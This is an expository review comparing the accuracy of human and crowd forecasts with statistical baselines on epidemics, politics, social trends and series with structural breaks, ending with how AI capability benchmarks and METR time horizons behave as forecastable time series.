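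The same method did less well on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that was spreading through the Americas for the first time. Twelve experts drew curves of total cases in 55 countries and territories. One week ahead, fewer than a third of the combined forecasts were within 10% of the outcome, and ten weeks ahead, more than half missed by over 50%. The crowd still beat each of its members. It finished in the top quarter of a US military research agency's forecasting contest but was not among the six winners.

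Farrow and colleagues conclude that crowds suit regular, well-recorded epidemics, but they also list making reasonable forecasts of new diseases as a strength of human judgment. Supporters of crowd forecasts for mpox stressed that second point. The evidence does not settle how well crowds forecast new diseases, because the result depends on what they are compared with. The mpox crowd looked good against curves fitted to three data points, but the chikungunya experts did not stand out against the best entries in an open contest.

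A crowd can look impressive when it is compared with a very weak baseline. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports forecasts from 562 people on 61 questions about 19 diseases. The crowd's average Brier score was 0.238, compared with 0.460 for giving every remaining answer the same probability. On the 54 questions that allowed a fair comparison, the average individual scored 0.466, no better than equal probabilities. Combining the forecasts helped a lot, but the study did not compare them with a time-series model.

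### Where Ebola would spread next

All these forecasts are for totals over a large area, but Ebola response teams need to know which districts will have cases next month. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) tested experts on this question near the end of the 2018–2020 outbreak of more than 3,300 cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

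Munday and colleagues conducted 40 interviews with 15 experts, mostly staff of the WHO and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. For each health zone, the expert spread 20 chips over ranges of case numbers, with each chip representing 5% probability. The researchers converted the answers into probabilities of at least 2, 6, 10 and 20 cases in the following month, and compared these with forecasts from two models fitted to the past 60 days of cases. In both models, a zone's cases depend on recent cases there and in other zones. In the gravity model, transmission between zones increases with their populations and decreases with distance. In the adjacency model, the disease can pass from one zone to another only if they are neighbors.

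Overall, the experts' average forecast and the models had similar Brier scores. The gravity model was the best forecast for the lowest threshold, at least two cases. The experts did better than the models in March 2020, when no zone reported any cases. Only one expert gave any zone more than a 50% chance of at least two cases that month, while the models were still projecting from the previous 60 days' cases.

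In earlier months it was the experts who stayed too close to recent events. They gave Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases in December and rated it a high risk again in January, but it had none in either month. In February, after two months with cases in Mabalako, they gave it a 60% chance of at least two, and it had none. Over the whole period, 12 of the 15 experts put the risk of at least two cases too high and the risk of at least 20 too low. For January they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22.

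The models had a timing advantage because they used data up to the last day before each month, while some interviews took place two weeks earlier. The outbreak was also ending, so most forecasts concerned zones where nothing happened, and a method that tends to predict values near zero will score well on such a sample.

Experts could also name zones that were not on the interviewers' list. When Munday and colleagues assigned a forecast of zero to every zone an expert did not name, the experts' average beat both models in every month, and adding the models to that average made it worse. But a forecast of zero for every unlisted zone would have been wrong only twice, when Butembo and Katwa passed the two-case threshold in December. Only two of the ten experts interviewed for that month had named them.

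## Geopolitical and social forecasts against statistical baselines

Health agencies count flu patients every week, but nobody publishes a weekly figure for most political questions, such as whether a ceasefire will hold. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy et al., 2023) gives the example of the Syrian civil war. A formula that predicts psychiatric patients' outcomes can learn from thousands of cases, while an analyst can compare Syria with only a limited number of other civil wars, all of them different. Simple models can therefore compete with people on only some political questions. The Good Judgment Project won its tournament against other research teams but had no model forecasts for most of the questions. Four other projects compared people with formulas directly.

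### Political experts and extrapolation

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years on the research behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 forecasts from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most of the questions had horizons of one, three or five years.

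*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes the question format. Each question had three possible answers, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock compared the experts with three kinds of baseline. One gave every answer the same probability, which Tetlock likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Another predicted that the recent past would continue. The most elaborate were autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a series from its own recent values and those of related series.

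The average expert did slightly better than assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes and slightly worse than simple extrapolation, and the statistical models beat everyone, according to an essay by Dan Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Qualifications and access to classified information made no difference, but style of thinking did. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many sources and often changed their minds "foxes". Hedgehogs did worse than equal probabilities, while foxes sometimes did slightly better than extrapolation.

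The experts in the book easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so people overstate the result when they cite it as proof that experts are useless. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that the sample of questions suffered from severe selection. As Collins explains the argument, Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so nobody could earn points by ruling out absurd outcomes such as GDP growth of a million percent. This helped the baseline that gave every answer equal probability. The objection weakens the comparison with that baseline, but not the one with extrapolation, because the extrapolation formulas were scored on the same hard questions.

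The study also measured how experts normally forecast rather than the best they could do. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity, there was no public contest to win, and each expert worked alone. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the finding more narrowly, saying that experts had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. In a 2015 talk published by Edge, Tetlock said that on questions five years ahead, hardly anyone does much better than assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, and those who do are no better than simple extrapolation.

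### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes in *Can policymakers trust forecasters* that later studies found the best human forecasters outperformed statistical models. The result depends heavily on which people and models are compared, as the two trials of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition show. The competition tested whether statistical models could improve human forecasts of politics, economics, health and security. Its rules required the models to run automatically, so no team could tune one by hand for a particular question.

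While the competition was looking for volunteers, Tetlock said in an interview that it was hard to imagine people doing much better than models on rich data such as economic growth in wealthy countries, but that good forecasters might still win by noticing trouble ahead (quoted in Collins, *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm*).

#### The 2018 trial

Andreas Beger and Michael Ward built an automatic ARIMA model for one of the teams in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Their paper, *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2018), covers three months of the first trial, with almost 49,000 forecasts on 156 questions. The average Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, was 0.32 for volunteers, 0.39 for the model and 0.43 for workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

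These averages cover different questions, because the model could forecast only the 49 that had a usable data series. On those 49, the paid workers scored 0.38 or 0.39, the same as the model. Volunteers scored 0.28 if they saw only the question, 0.23 if they also saw a chart of past data, and 0.32 if they saw the chart and the model's forecast. These are averages of individual scores, so volunteers' forecasts beat the model's on average even without being combined. However, the averages don't adjust for people choosing which questions to answer and when.

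The results varied widely by subject. The table shows eight of the fourteen groups of questions.

| Subject | Questions | Model | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World food prices | 3 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| US financial series | 2 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Series from the OECD, such as interest rates | 7 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Oil production | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Stock prices | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
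| Protests and violence, five possible answers | 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Killings by Boko Haram | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Volunteers did best on monthly economic series. Beger and Ward point out that volunteers could use news from within the month for these forecasts. On stock prices, which already reflect the news, people and the model did about equally well.

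The model was more accurate than people on counts of violent events and hacking. The sources for these counts are lists of individual incidents, which a forecaster has to add up to see any trend. The team's software did this automatically, but many people probably could not, so the model may have had more usable information.

Faulty data also hurt the model. OPEC publishes its oil production figures in PDF reports that software struggles to read, so the team used a substitute source, which put Iraq's production in the wrong answer range. The model scored 0.25 on the question about Iraq's output in May 2018. Volunteers who saw a chart of the same wrong figures scored 0.07, although they made only five forecasts. With two to seven questions per subject, any of these differences could also be due to chance.

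The volunteers who saw the model's forecasts also did worse than the chart-only group on questions that had no chart and no model forecast, scoring 0.38 against 0.26. The two groups therefore probably differed in some way besides seeing the forecasts, and the forecasts may not have misled the volunteers who saw them.

#### The 2019 trial

The second trial ran from April to November 2019, with 1,085 people and 398 questions that stayed open for an average of 87 days. Participants again came from Mechanical Turk and earned $20 for each week in which they made at least five forecasts. About half used the platform that Benjamin and colleagues had built. The other half, the control group, used a separate platform without charts or model forecasts.

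Benjamin and colleagues compared two automatic models with people who saw charts but no model forecasts, using 153 questions. One was an ARIMA model and the other averaged ARIMA with exponential smoothing. Both models beat the weaker of two human benchmarks and came slightly behind the best combination of human forecasts, which gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The paper describes the weaker benchmark both as average human performance and as a simple average of human forecasts. If it was a simple average, the models beat an unweighted crowd and lost only to a weighted one.

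A few terrible model forecasts, some caused by bad data, account for part of the models' deficit. People and models also failed on different questions. Across questions, the scores of the better model and the best human combination correlated at only 0.3.

The best combination of human and model forecasts had a Brier score of 0.307, 10% better than the control group's best score of 0.340. The combination used forecasts from both groups, so it had twice as many people as the control group. When Benjamin and colleagues applied their weighting method to both groups' human forecasts alone, they got 97% of this improvement, and adding model forecasts at that stage supplied the remaining 3%.

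About two thirds of the people on the team's platform could also see model forecasts while they worked. On questions with a strong model, their combined forecasts scored 6% better than those of people who could not see any model forecasts. Among individuals, only skilled forecasters benefited. None of the gains from the models was statistically significant on its own, but models helped more when few people answered a question. When Benjamin and colleagues simulated this by deleting forecasters at random, the hybrid's accuracy fell much less than the human crowd's.

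### Social scientists in the first year of COVID-19

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) reported two tournaments that tested academics on the subjects they study. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of US data, ending in March 2020, and forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose from 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main political party, political polarization, and attitudes about race and gender. The second had 120 teams, six more months of data, and horizons of up to six months.

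The Collaborative scored accuracy by dividing the forecasts' average absolute error by the average size of the series' past monthly changes. If a series usually moves by 2 points a month and the forecasts miss by 5, the score is 2.5. In the first tournament, the average score was above 1 for nine of the 12 measures, which looks bad because a no-change forecast one month ahead would have scored 1 on the past data.

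Even the best possible forecast of a random walk would average a score of 2.4 over a year. By the square-root rule, it would score √1 one month ahead, √2 two months ahead and √12 twelve months ahead. A score of 1 is therefore not a reasonable expectation for a whole year, and a comparison with formulas that forecast the same months is more informative.

The formulas were the historical average, a random walk and a straight trend line. In the first tournament, the scientists were significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 measures, openly stated stereotypes about women and careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all about racial or gender bias. Their errors on political polarization in the second tournament were about twice as large as the trend line's.

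Beating all three formulas is a demanding test, because nobody knew in advance which would do best on each measure. The scientists beat the formulas' average performance on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second.

The Collaborative also asked 802 members of the public for forecasts, using the same data. Scientists did better on four of the 12 measures, with no significant difference on the other eight. Teams that used past data were more accurate than teams that relied on theory or intuition, the basis for 42% of the forecasts in the first tournament. Simple statistical methods did better than complex ones. Having published research on the subject helped a little, but the scientists' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

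### A crowd against projections on Foretell

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran a forecasting platform called Foretell. CSET reported results for the first 16 questions about quantities with a historical record, such as trade between the United States and China. The baseline for each question was an exponential smoothing projection.

To compare quantities with different units, CSET divided each error by the width of the projection's 95% range. For US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion and the outcome was $560 billion. The range was $151 billion wide, so the projection's error was 75/151 = 0.50 and the crowd's was 50/151 = 0.33.

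Across the 16 questions, the crowd's mean error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.56 (0.55 elsewhere in the article), for a relative score of 0.61. The crowd was better on eight questions and the projection on three. CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

The projection's errors were larger than its own ranges implied. If the errors had followed a bell curve and the ranges had been the right width, the mean error would have been about 0.20 of the full range, or 0.41 if CSET measured errors against half the range, from the center to the edge. The crowd's advantage came when many trends were breaking. Two outcomes, the share of software jobs that allowed remote work and the share of O-1 visas that went to Chinese citizens, were more than a full range away from the projection. The pandemic probably explains some of these breaks. The same projections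 would have been harder to beat in calmer times.

CSET advises caution for several reasons. The sample is small. If each side had an even chance on the 11 questions with a clear winner, the crowd would win eight or more about 11% of the time. The questions covered periods of different lengths. Some stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer.

That last problem probably cannot explain the whole lead. If a question asked for a yearly total of 12 independent monthly amounts, a forecaster would need to have seen between seven and eight months of data to cut the typical error by 39%, the size of the crowd's lead. CSET also recalculated the crowd's forecast from an earlier date for the questions with the highest risk, and the difference was immaterial.

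Four of the crowd's biggest misses were on two subjects. The crowd expected US military spending on AI contracts and AI grants to rise well above the projection, but both came in below it. It also expected investment in facial recognition companies and media controversy about the technology to stay on trend, but both fell sharply.

### Where people beat the formulas

Benjamin and colleagues tried to find out which questions people forecast better than models, and vice versa. They checked many features of the questions and the data but found no clear pattern. Their best attempt was a machine-learning model for identifying forecasts that would beat the human crowd. Given one that did and one that didn't, it would pick the right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing the four projects suggests some patterns, but the projects also differed in their questions, participants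 and baselines.

Forecasters did worse against formulas when researchers scored them individually. In Tetlock's data, the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, and the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The two averages were about equally accurate because the hedgehogs' extreme errors were in different directions and canceled out. The Forecasting Collaborative scored teams separately, so its results describe the typical team, not the combined forecast of all 86. Foretell's results are for the crowd's mean forecast.

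Averaging would probably not have corrected the social scientists' errors, however, because their forecasts missed in the same direction. On most measures, their forecasts and the public's started close to the last few values they had seen, and the pandemic then pushed many of the measures away from those values. The Collaborative's errors were larger for the first six months of the pandemic year than for the next six, when many series began returning to normal.

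Forecasters also lose to formulas when they expect too much change. Suppose 10% of leaders lose office in a given period. A formula that assigns a 10% probability to every leader has an average Brier score of 0.090, on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who says 30% for every leader scores 0.130. Suppose a well-informed forecaster can pick out the fifth of leaders at greatest risk. If 25% of those leaders fall, compared with 6.25% of the others, correct probabilities for both groups give an average score of 0.084. Compared with the formula, knowing which leaders are in trouble improves the score by 6%, while exaggerating the overall risk makes it 44% worse. LeCompte points out in a summary of *Expert Political Judgment* that hedgehogs in particular predicted too much change. The amateurs who forecast currency crashes on Metaculus made a similar mistake.

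Specialists can still know something useful about slow-moving outcomes. The 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues used forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small, and the study was not designed to test specialists against a formula.

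Tetlock and colleagues also discuss a calculation that people often get wrong. If an event has a constant and independent probability f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and leaving the figure unchanged gives 1%. Adding causes little error over short horizons. For example, a risk of 1% a month compounds to 11.4% over a year, and adding gives 12%. But leaving the figure at 1% is still far too low. A base-rate formula adjusts for the length of the period automatically.

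Fresh news probably helped the 2018 volunteers, as it helped the economists in the Philadelphia survey, but the social scientists received no newer figures than their baselines used. When the Collaborative gave them six more months of data, their error for November 2020 to April 2021 fell from 2.54 to 1.99. Part of this improvement may come from the shorter horizon, although the Collaborative credits the new data. Teams that revised their forecasts from the first tournament were not detectably more accurate than teams that had just joined. The longer data series probably helped, but a formula could use it too.

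## Why the crowd's advantage shrinks with the horizon in some series and grows in others

The economists in the Philadelphia survey lost most of their lead on inflation and GDP growth by the time the horizon reached a year, while the mpox crowd's lead over a random walk grew with each extra week of horizon. Much of the difference comes from drift, the average amount by which a series grows per period, and from how well the crowd estimates it.

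### Errors at each horizon

Suppose a series grows by m per period on average, plus a random shock with variance 1. Three methods forecast it h periods ahead, with these expected squared errors:

- no change: h²m² + h
- trend fitted to the last n changes: h(1 + h/n)
- crowd: h²b² + h + c

All three expected squared errors include h, the variance of the coming shocks, which none of the methods can predict. The no-change forecast also misses the whole drift, and the trend forecast misses by the error in its estimated drift. The crowd misjudges the drift by b per period, and its forecast still contains noise with variance c after averaging. Because an error in the drift builds up each period, its square is multiplied by h², while c stays the same at every horizon.

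The table uses m = 0.5, n = 10 and c = 1.

| Horizon | No change | Trend | Crowd, b = 0.2 | Crowd, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 2.04 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 3.16 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 5.60 | 5.64 | 7.56 |
| 8 | 24.00 | 14.40 | 11.56 | 19.24 |

With b = 0.2, the crowd loses to the no-change forecast one period ahead but beats it four periods ahead. The crowd roughly ties the trend forecast at four periods and has a 20% lower error than the trend at eight. With b = 0.4, the trend forecast is best at every horizon.

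The crowd overtakes the no-change forecast when h² is greater than c/(m² − b²), and the trend when h² is greater than c/(1/n − b²). With b = 0.2, this happens after 2.2 and 4.1 periods respectively. The crowd can overtake the trend only if b is smaller than 1/√n, the standard error of the trend's estimated drift. This limit is 0.32 for ten past changes and 0.16 for forty, so a crowd with b = 0.2 would lose at every horizon to a trend fitted to forty changes. The longer a series has grown at a steady rate, the harder it is for a crowd to improve on the fitted trend.

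The noise c matters most at short horizons. The best forecast of a random walk repeats the latest value, so a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary exactly as much as the series. *How do people predict a random walk?* (Spicer, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that people's predictions vary more than the series does. In two experiments, models in which people predict by mentally sampling possible outcomes best matched people's behavior. Another cause, according to *Human judgment*, is that people want their forecasts to look like the past data, so they add ups and downs where a flat line would be better. This noise should differ from person to person, and averaging would then remove much of it. If c falls to 0.2, the crowd with b = 0.2 ties the no-change forecast one period ahead and beats the trend from the second period on.

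Economists also know something about the next shock. If they can account for a share s of its variance, the crowd's lead over the no-change forecast, in squared error, is

h²(m² − b²) + s − c

Without drift, only s − c remains, and the relative score moves toward 1 as the horizon grows. In a series with strong drift, the first term soon dominates. The crowd with b = 0.2 in the table has a relative score of 1.63 one period ahead, 0.71 at four periods and 0.48 at eight. Cumulative case counts have strong drift, whereas inflation and GDP growth have little.

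### When the drift changes

A structural break can change a series' drift. If the drift changes from m to m′ on the day of the forecast, the expected squared error of a trend fitted to the old data rises by h²(m′ − m)² at a horizon of h periods. A change of 1 in the drift adds 1 to the expected squared error one period ahead, 16 at four periods and 64 at eight.

The penalty shrinks as new data replace old. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive the error one period ahead for a random walk whose drift has changed. If k of the n changes in the window came after the break, the same reasoning gives the error h periods ahead:

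h + h²[(m′ − m)² × ((n − k)/n)² + 1/n]

The table shows the expected squared error four periods ahead for a series that had been growing by 1 per period and then stopped growing.

| Changes since the break | Trend from 3 changes | Trend from 10 changes | Trend from 20 changes | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 9.3 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
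| 5 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The shortest window recovers within three periods, but its error then stays at 9.3, almost twice the error the longest window eventually reaches. The no-change forecast recovers at once because it has no estimated drift to go out of date. It does well here only because growth stopped. If growth had doubled from 1 to 2 instead, the trend columns would be the same, but the no-change error would rise to 68.

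After a break in the level of a series, the no-change forecast recovers faster than an autoregression, which keeps pulling its forecasts toward the old average. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that such breaks are the main reason economic forecasts suddenly become much worse than a model's past fit would suggest. Leaving out relevant variables makes a model less accurate, but without a break its errors stay about as large as before.

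Using methods that adapt quickly has been compared to buying insurance. One such method replaces a model's long-run growth rate with the latest observed change. One change is a very noisy estimate, so the errors vary more in calm periods, but a long streak of misses in the same direction becomes much less likely.

### How many observations reveal a break

How quickly a break in trend becomes detectable depends on the type of noise. A forecaster who tests at the 1% level whether new observations still fit the old trend has a 90% chance of detecting a break once the series has moved about 3.86 standard errors from that trend. This is the sum of the 2.58 needed for significance and the 1.28 needed to raise the chance of detection to 90%.

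Let δ be the change in drift, measured in standard deviations of the noise. After k periods, the series is kδ away from the old trend's projection. If the noise is scatter around a fixed line, the standard error stays at 1, and detecting the change takes 3.86/δ periods. In a random walk, the shocks accumulate, so the standard error is √k and detecting the change takes (3.86/δ)² periods.

| Change in drift (δ) | Scatter around a fixed line | Random walk with drift |
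|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 60 |

The middle column agrees with simulations by Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*. They generated 10,000 series of 80 observations scattered around a line, then changed the slope. Their test found changes of at least four standard deviations more than 90% of the time after one new observation, and changes of at least two standard deviations after the second. After four or five observations, it easily found breaks of almost any size. Detection is much slower in the random-walk column, where 15 observations take almost four years on quarterly data. These figures also assume that the forecaster knows the old drift exactly, so detection takes longer when the record before the break is short.

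Castle and colleagues applied their method to UK consumer prices, which began to rise quickly in 2021. They had to add a new trend four times in under three years, the first three times only after a second large error in the same direction and the last time after a single large error. After they added one in response to large errors in April and May 2022, their forecasts of the price level for the next 16 months had a root-mean-square error of 0.47% and showed annual inflation peaking and then falling. However, they ran this test after the outcomes were known, and each model's forecasts went badly wrong at the next break.

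### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding all the data from before a break is often a mistake. Older data bias the forecast, but they also reduce the noise in the estimate. They find that a forecaster should keep more old data when the break is small or recent, or when the series became noisier after it.

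The error formula for a changed drift shows how much. For k changes since the break, the error is lowest with a window of

k / (1 − 1/(2kδ²))

changes, and if 2kδ² is 1 or less, the forecaster should use the entire history. Suppose there have been three changes since the break. If the drift changed by half a standard deviation, the best window has nine changes, six of them from before the break. If it changed by two standard deviations, the best window has only the three new ones.

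Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, ask how large a break must be before a forecast from the newer data alone beats one from the full history. If the date of the break is known, the threshold is one standard deviation of the forecast distribution. In the drift example this equals √(1/k + 1/p), where p is the number of changes before the break. With three new changes and twenty old ones, the drift must change by more than 0.62. If the date is unknown, the threshold can be up to three times as high. Boot and Pick tested a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series and found two to three times fewer breaks worth modeling than a standard test indicates. Forecasts that allowed only for those breaks were more accurate on average than forecasts that allowed for every break the standard test found.

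A forecaster who doesn't know when the drift shifted can also average the forecasts from many windows. Pesaran and Pick work through an example with 100 past changes, in which the drift shifted by one standard deviation ten changes ago. A forecast from all 100 changes has an expected squared error of 1.82 one period ahead. Averaging the forecasts from every window of 5 to 100 changes lowers it to 1.51. If there was no break, averaging raises the error by only 0.008. They also tried estimating the break date with a standard procedure and using only later data. This was worse than averaging for shifts of up to 0.75 standard deviations and better for shifts of a full one.

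A forecaster who already knew the date of the break could use only the last ten changes, for an error of 1.10. In this example, knowing that date alone reduces the error by a further 0.41.

### Seeing the cause before the data change

People can sometimes learn the date of a break from the news. According to Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, a break is predictable only if relevant information is available beforehand and the forecaster can choose and estimate a suitable model before the break. News often provides that information. In the UK price data, Castle, Doornik and Hendry acknowledge that the April 2022 break would not have surprised anyone, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine and energy prices were rising. Their method, which used only past prices, still needed the April and May figures. Their *Forecasting after the start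 of a break in trend* examines the sharp change in British demand for money after the 1984 Finance Act. Anyone who followed the Act knew when a change might begin.

The size of the change is harder to judge. Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations suggest that knowing the date can improve forecasts even when the size is unknown. A rough idea of the size also helps. Suppose the drift changes by 1 and a crowd immediately recognizes half of the change (b = 0.5). With c = 1, the crowd's error four periods ahead is 9.0. The trend fitted to ten changes has a higher error until six changes after the break.

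Business forecasts give some evidence that people improve statistical forecasts most when they know something important. *Human judgment* describes a study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies whose staff could adjust a statistical forecast. Large adjustments improved accuracy on average, while small ones, which were more common, reduced it. The chapter suggests that staff mostly made the large ones in response to events missing from the model, such as promotions. But information does not guarantee a good forecast. The Bank of England made large errors on inflation in 2021 and 2022, despite having far more information than past prices.

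### Trend damping

People tend to forecast below a rising trend and above a falling one, a habit psychologists call trend damping. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations. People might start from the last value and add too little for the trend. They might move their forecasts toward the average trend of the other series in the same experiment. Or they might have learned from everyday life that growth usually slows.

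In the first experiment, participants saw charts of 50 past sales figures and forecast the next eight. Harvey and Reimers analyzed the answers of 662 people. Participants damped most of the steep trends but forecast too much growth for the shallowest ones. Adjusting too little from the last value cannot explain the second error, because people adjusted too much. Both errors were larger when the data were noisier. People also gave higher forecasts for the same series if the other series in their session were steeper. A second experiment, with paid participants and straight-line trends, gave similar results.

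In the third experiment, each person saw only one series, so they had no other trends to average it with. People still damped steep trends and, to a lesser extent, exaggerated shallow ones. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people combine the trend they see with the growth they are used to, and rely more on familiar growth when the data are unclear. This is often sensible, since much real growth levels off and formulas that damp the trend did well in the M competitions.

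Averaging cannot remove this bias, because most members of a crowd share it. If everyone expects 60% of the true drift, a drift of 0.5 gives b = 0.2 and a drift of 1 gives b = 0.4. Such a crowd does worse than a trend fitted to ten changes at every horizon if the drift is greater than 0.79. Damping therefore adds the most error in series that grow quickly and steadily. If growth slows from 1 to 0.6, the same crowd is exactly right and the old trend is too high. If growth speeds up, as it did in several measures of AI capability in 2024, the crowd is further off than the old trend.

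The direction of the trend can matter too, because people have particular difficulty with falling series, according to *Going up–going down* (1997). Harvey and Reimers mention several possible reasons, including that people see rising series more often, are optimistic about things like sales, and expect someone to act to reverse a decline.

People's ranges are also a poor guide to the uncertainty around a trend. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, 350 MBA students made forecasts and gave ranges for 18 series. Compared with ranges from a regression, the students' ranges depended too little on how noisy the series was.

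### Experiments on series with breaks

*Wisdom of crowds and forecasting time series subject to structural breaks* (Weichselbaumer, 2025) reviews three experiments on how people forecast after a break. In one, from 1993, O'Connor and colleagues asked 17 students to forecast ten series and warned them that the series might change. The students' errors rose at the change and stayed higher than before, even after the series had settled. They tended to treat the break as noise and expect a return to the old level.

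Durbach and Montibeller (2018) had 96 students forecast share prices that suddenly fell. Only 10% of the forecasts made after the fall were at or below the fallen price. The students were right to expect a rebound, but they underestimated its size.

Becker and colleagues (2009) paid 120 students for accuracy and did not tell them that breaks might occur. The average forecast beat 109 of the 120 students. After a single break, the forecasts soon settled again. In series with two breaks, the students took longer to adjust, and half forecast three breaks.

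These results fit a pattern that *Human judgment* calls system neglect. Forecasters react strongly to recent data without considering how the whole series behaves, so they overreact to brief shocks and underreact to lasting shifts. A single large error looks the same in both cases, so Castle, Doornik and Hendry usually waited for a second one before changing the trend. Their rule then adopts the new trend in full, whereas people often adjust only partway.

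Weichselbaumer's own experiment tested whether a crowd could anticipate breaks by having 71 participants forecast 12 artificial series, at least nine of which changed direction or jumped suddenly. The crowd was more accurate than at least 59% of its members on every series. It often expected a change at the right time but in the wrong direction, and it underestimated the size of the jumps it foresaw. At the first break, its average error was about 80 points on a scale of 0 to 200.

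The errors stayed high in the next four periods, at 66 to 70 points on average. Participants forecast five periods at a time and the break came in the first, so they made all five forecasts before seeing it, and the later errors do not show that they adapted slowly. They also could not have known the direction of the break, because the series were invented and came without the names or news that could give a real crowd an advantage at a break.

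The experiment does show damping before the first break. On series that began by rising, the crowd's average error over the first five forecasts was 25 points, and it beat only 37% of its members. Most of these series rose by exactly 10 points per period. A straight line would have forecast them perfectly, and repeating the last value would have missed by 30 points on average, only slightly more than the crowd did. Some of the crowd's error may have come from caution, because Weichselbaumer had warned participants about breaks.

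Adding people did not help when nobody had information about the break. For upward jumps, random groups of three, five or nine participants had an average error of 80.4 points, compared with 80.7 for all 71.

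## AI capability measures as time series

People who forecast AI progress get relevant news every day, unlike the participants in Weichselbaumer's experiment, but even the best-known AI capability series have at most a few dozen points.

### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Researchers plot each model's score against its release date, and many follow only the frontier series, the best score achieved by each date.

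A percentage cannot pass 100, which makes steady progress look like a slowdown near that limit. If the odds that the best model answers correctly double every four months, a score that starts at 20% rises to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The four-month gain shrinks from a peak of 17 points to 5, although the odds keep doubling. On the logit scale, the same series is a straight line. Mistakes in the answer key can lower the real ceiling by a few points, and then even extending the logit line gives forecasts that are too high near the end.

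Scores on many benchmarks also start low by design. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, point out that some designers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. They add that benchmarks saturate faster and faster, with top models soon scoring too close to perfect for the scores to separate them. Each replacement benchmark starts a new series in its own units, so few of these series last long enough to show a change of trend.

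### METR's time horizons

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, wanted a scale with no upper limit that could cover both weak and strong models, so they assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. They paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took.

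METR then runs each AI model on every task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes people, the model's odds of success are

odds = (h/t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The formula gives it a 98% chance on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is a little over an hour.

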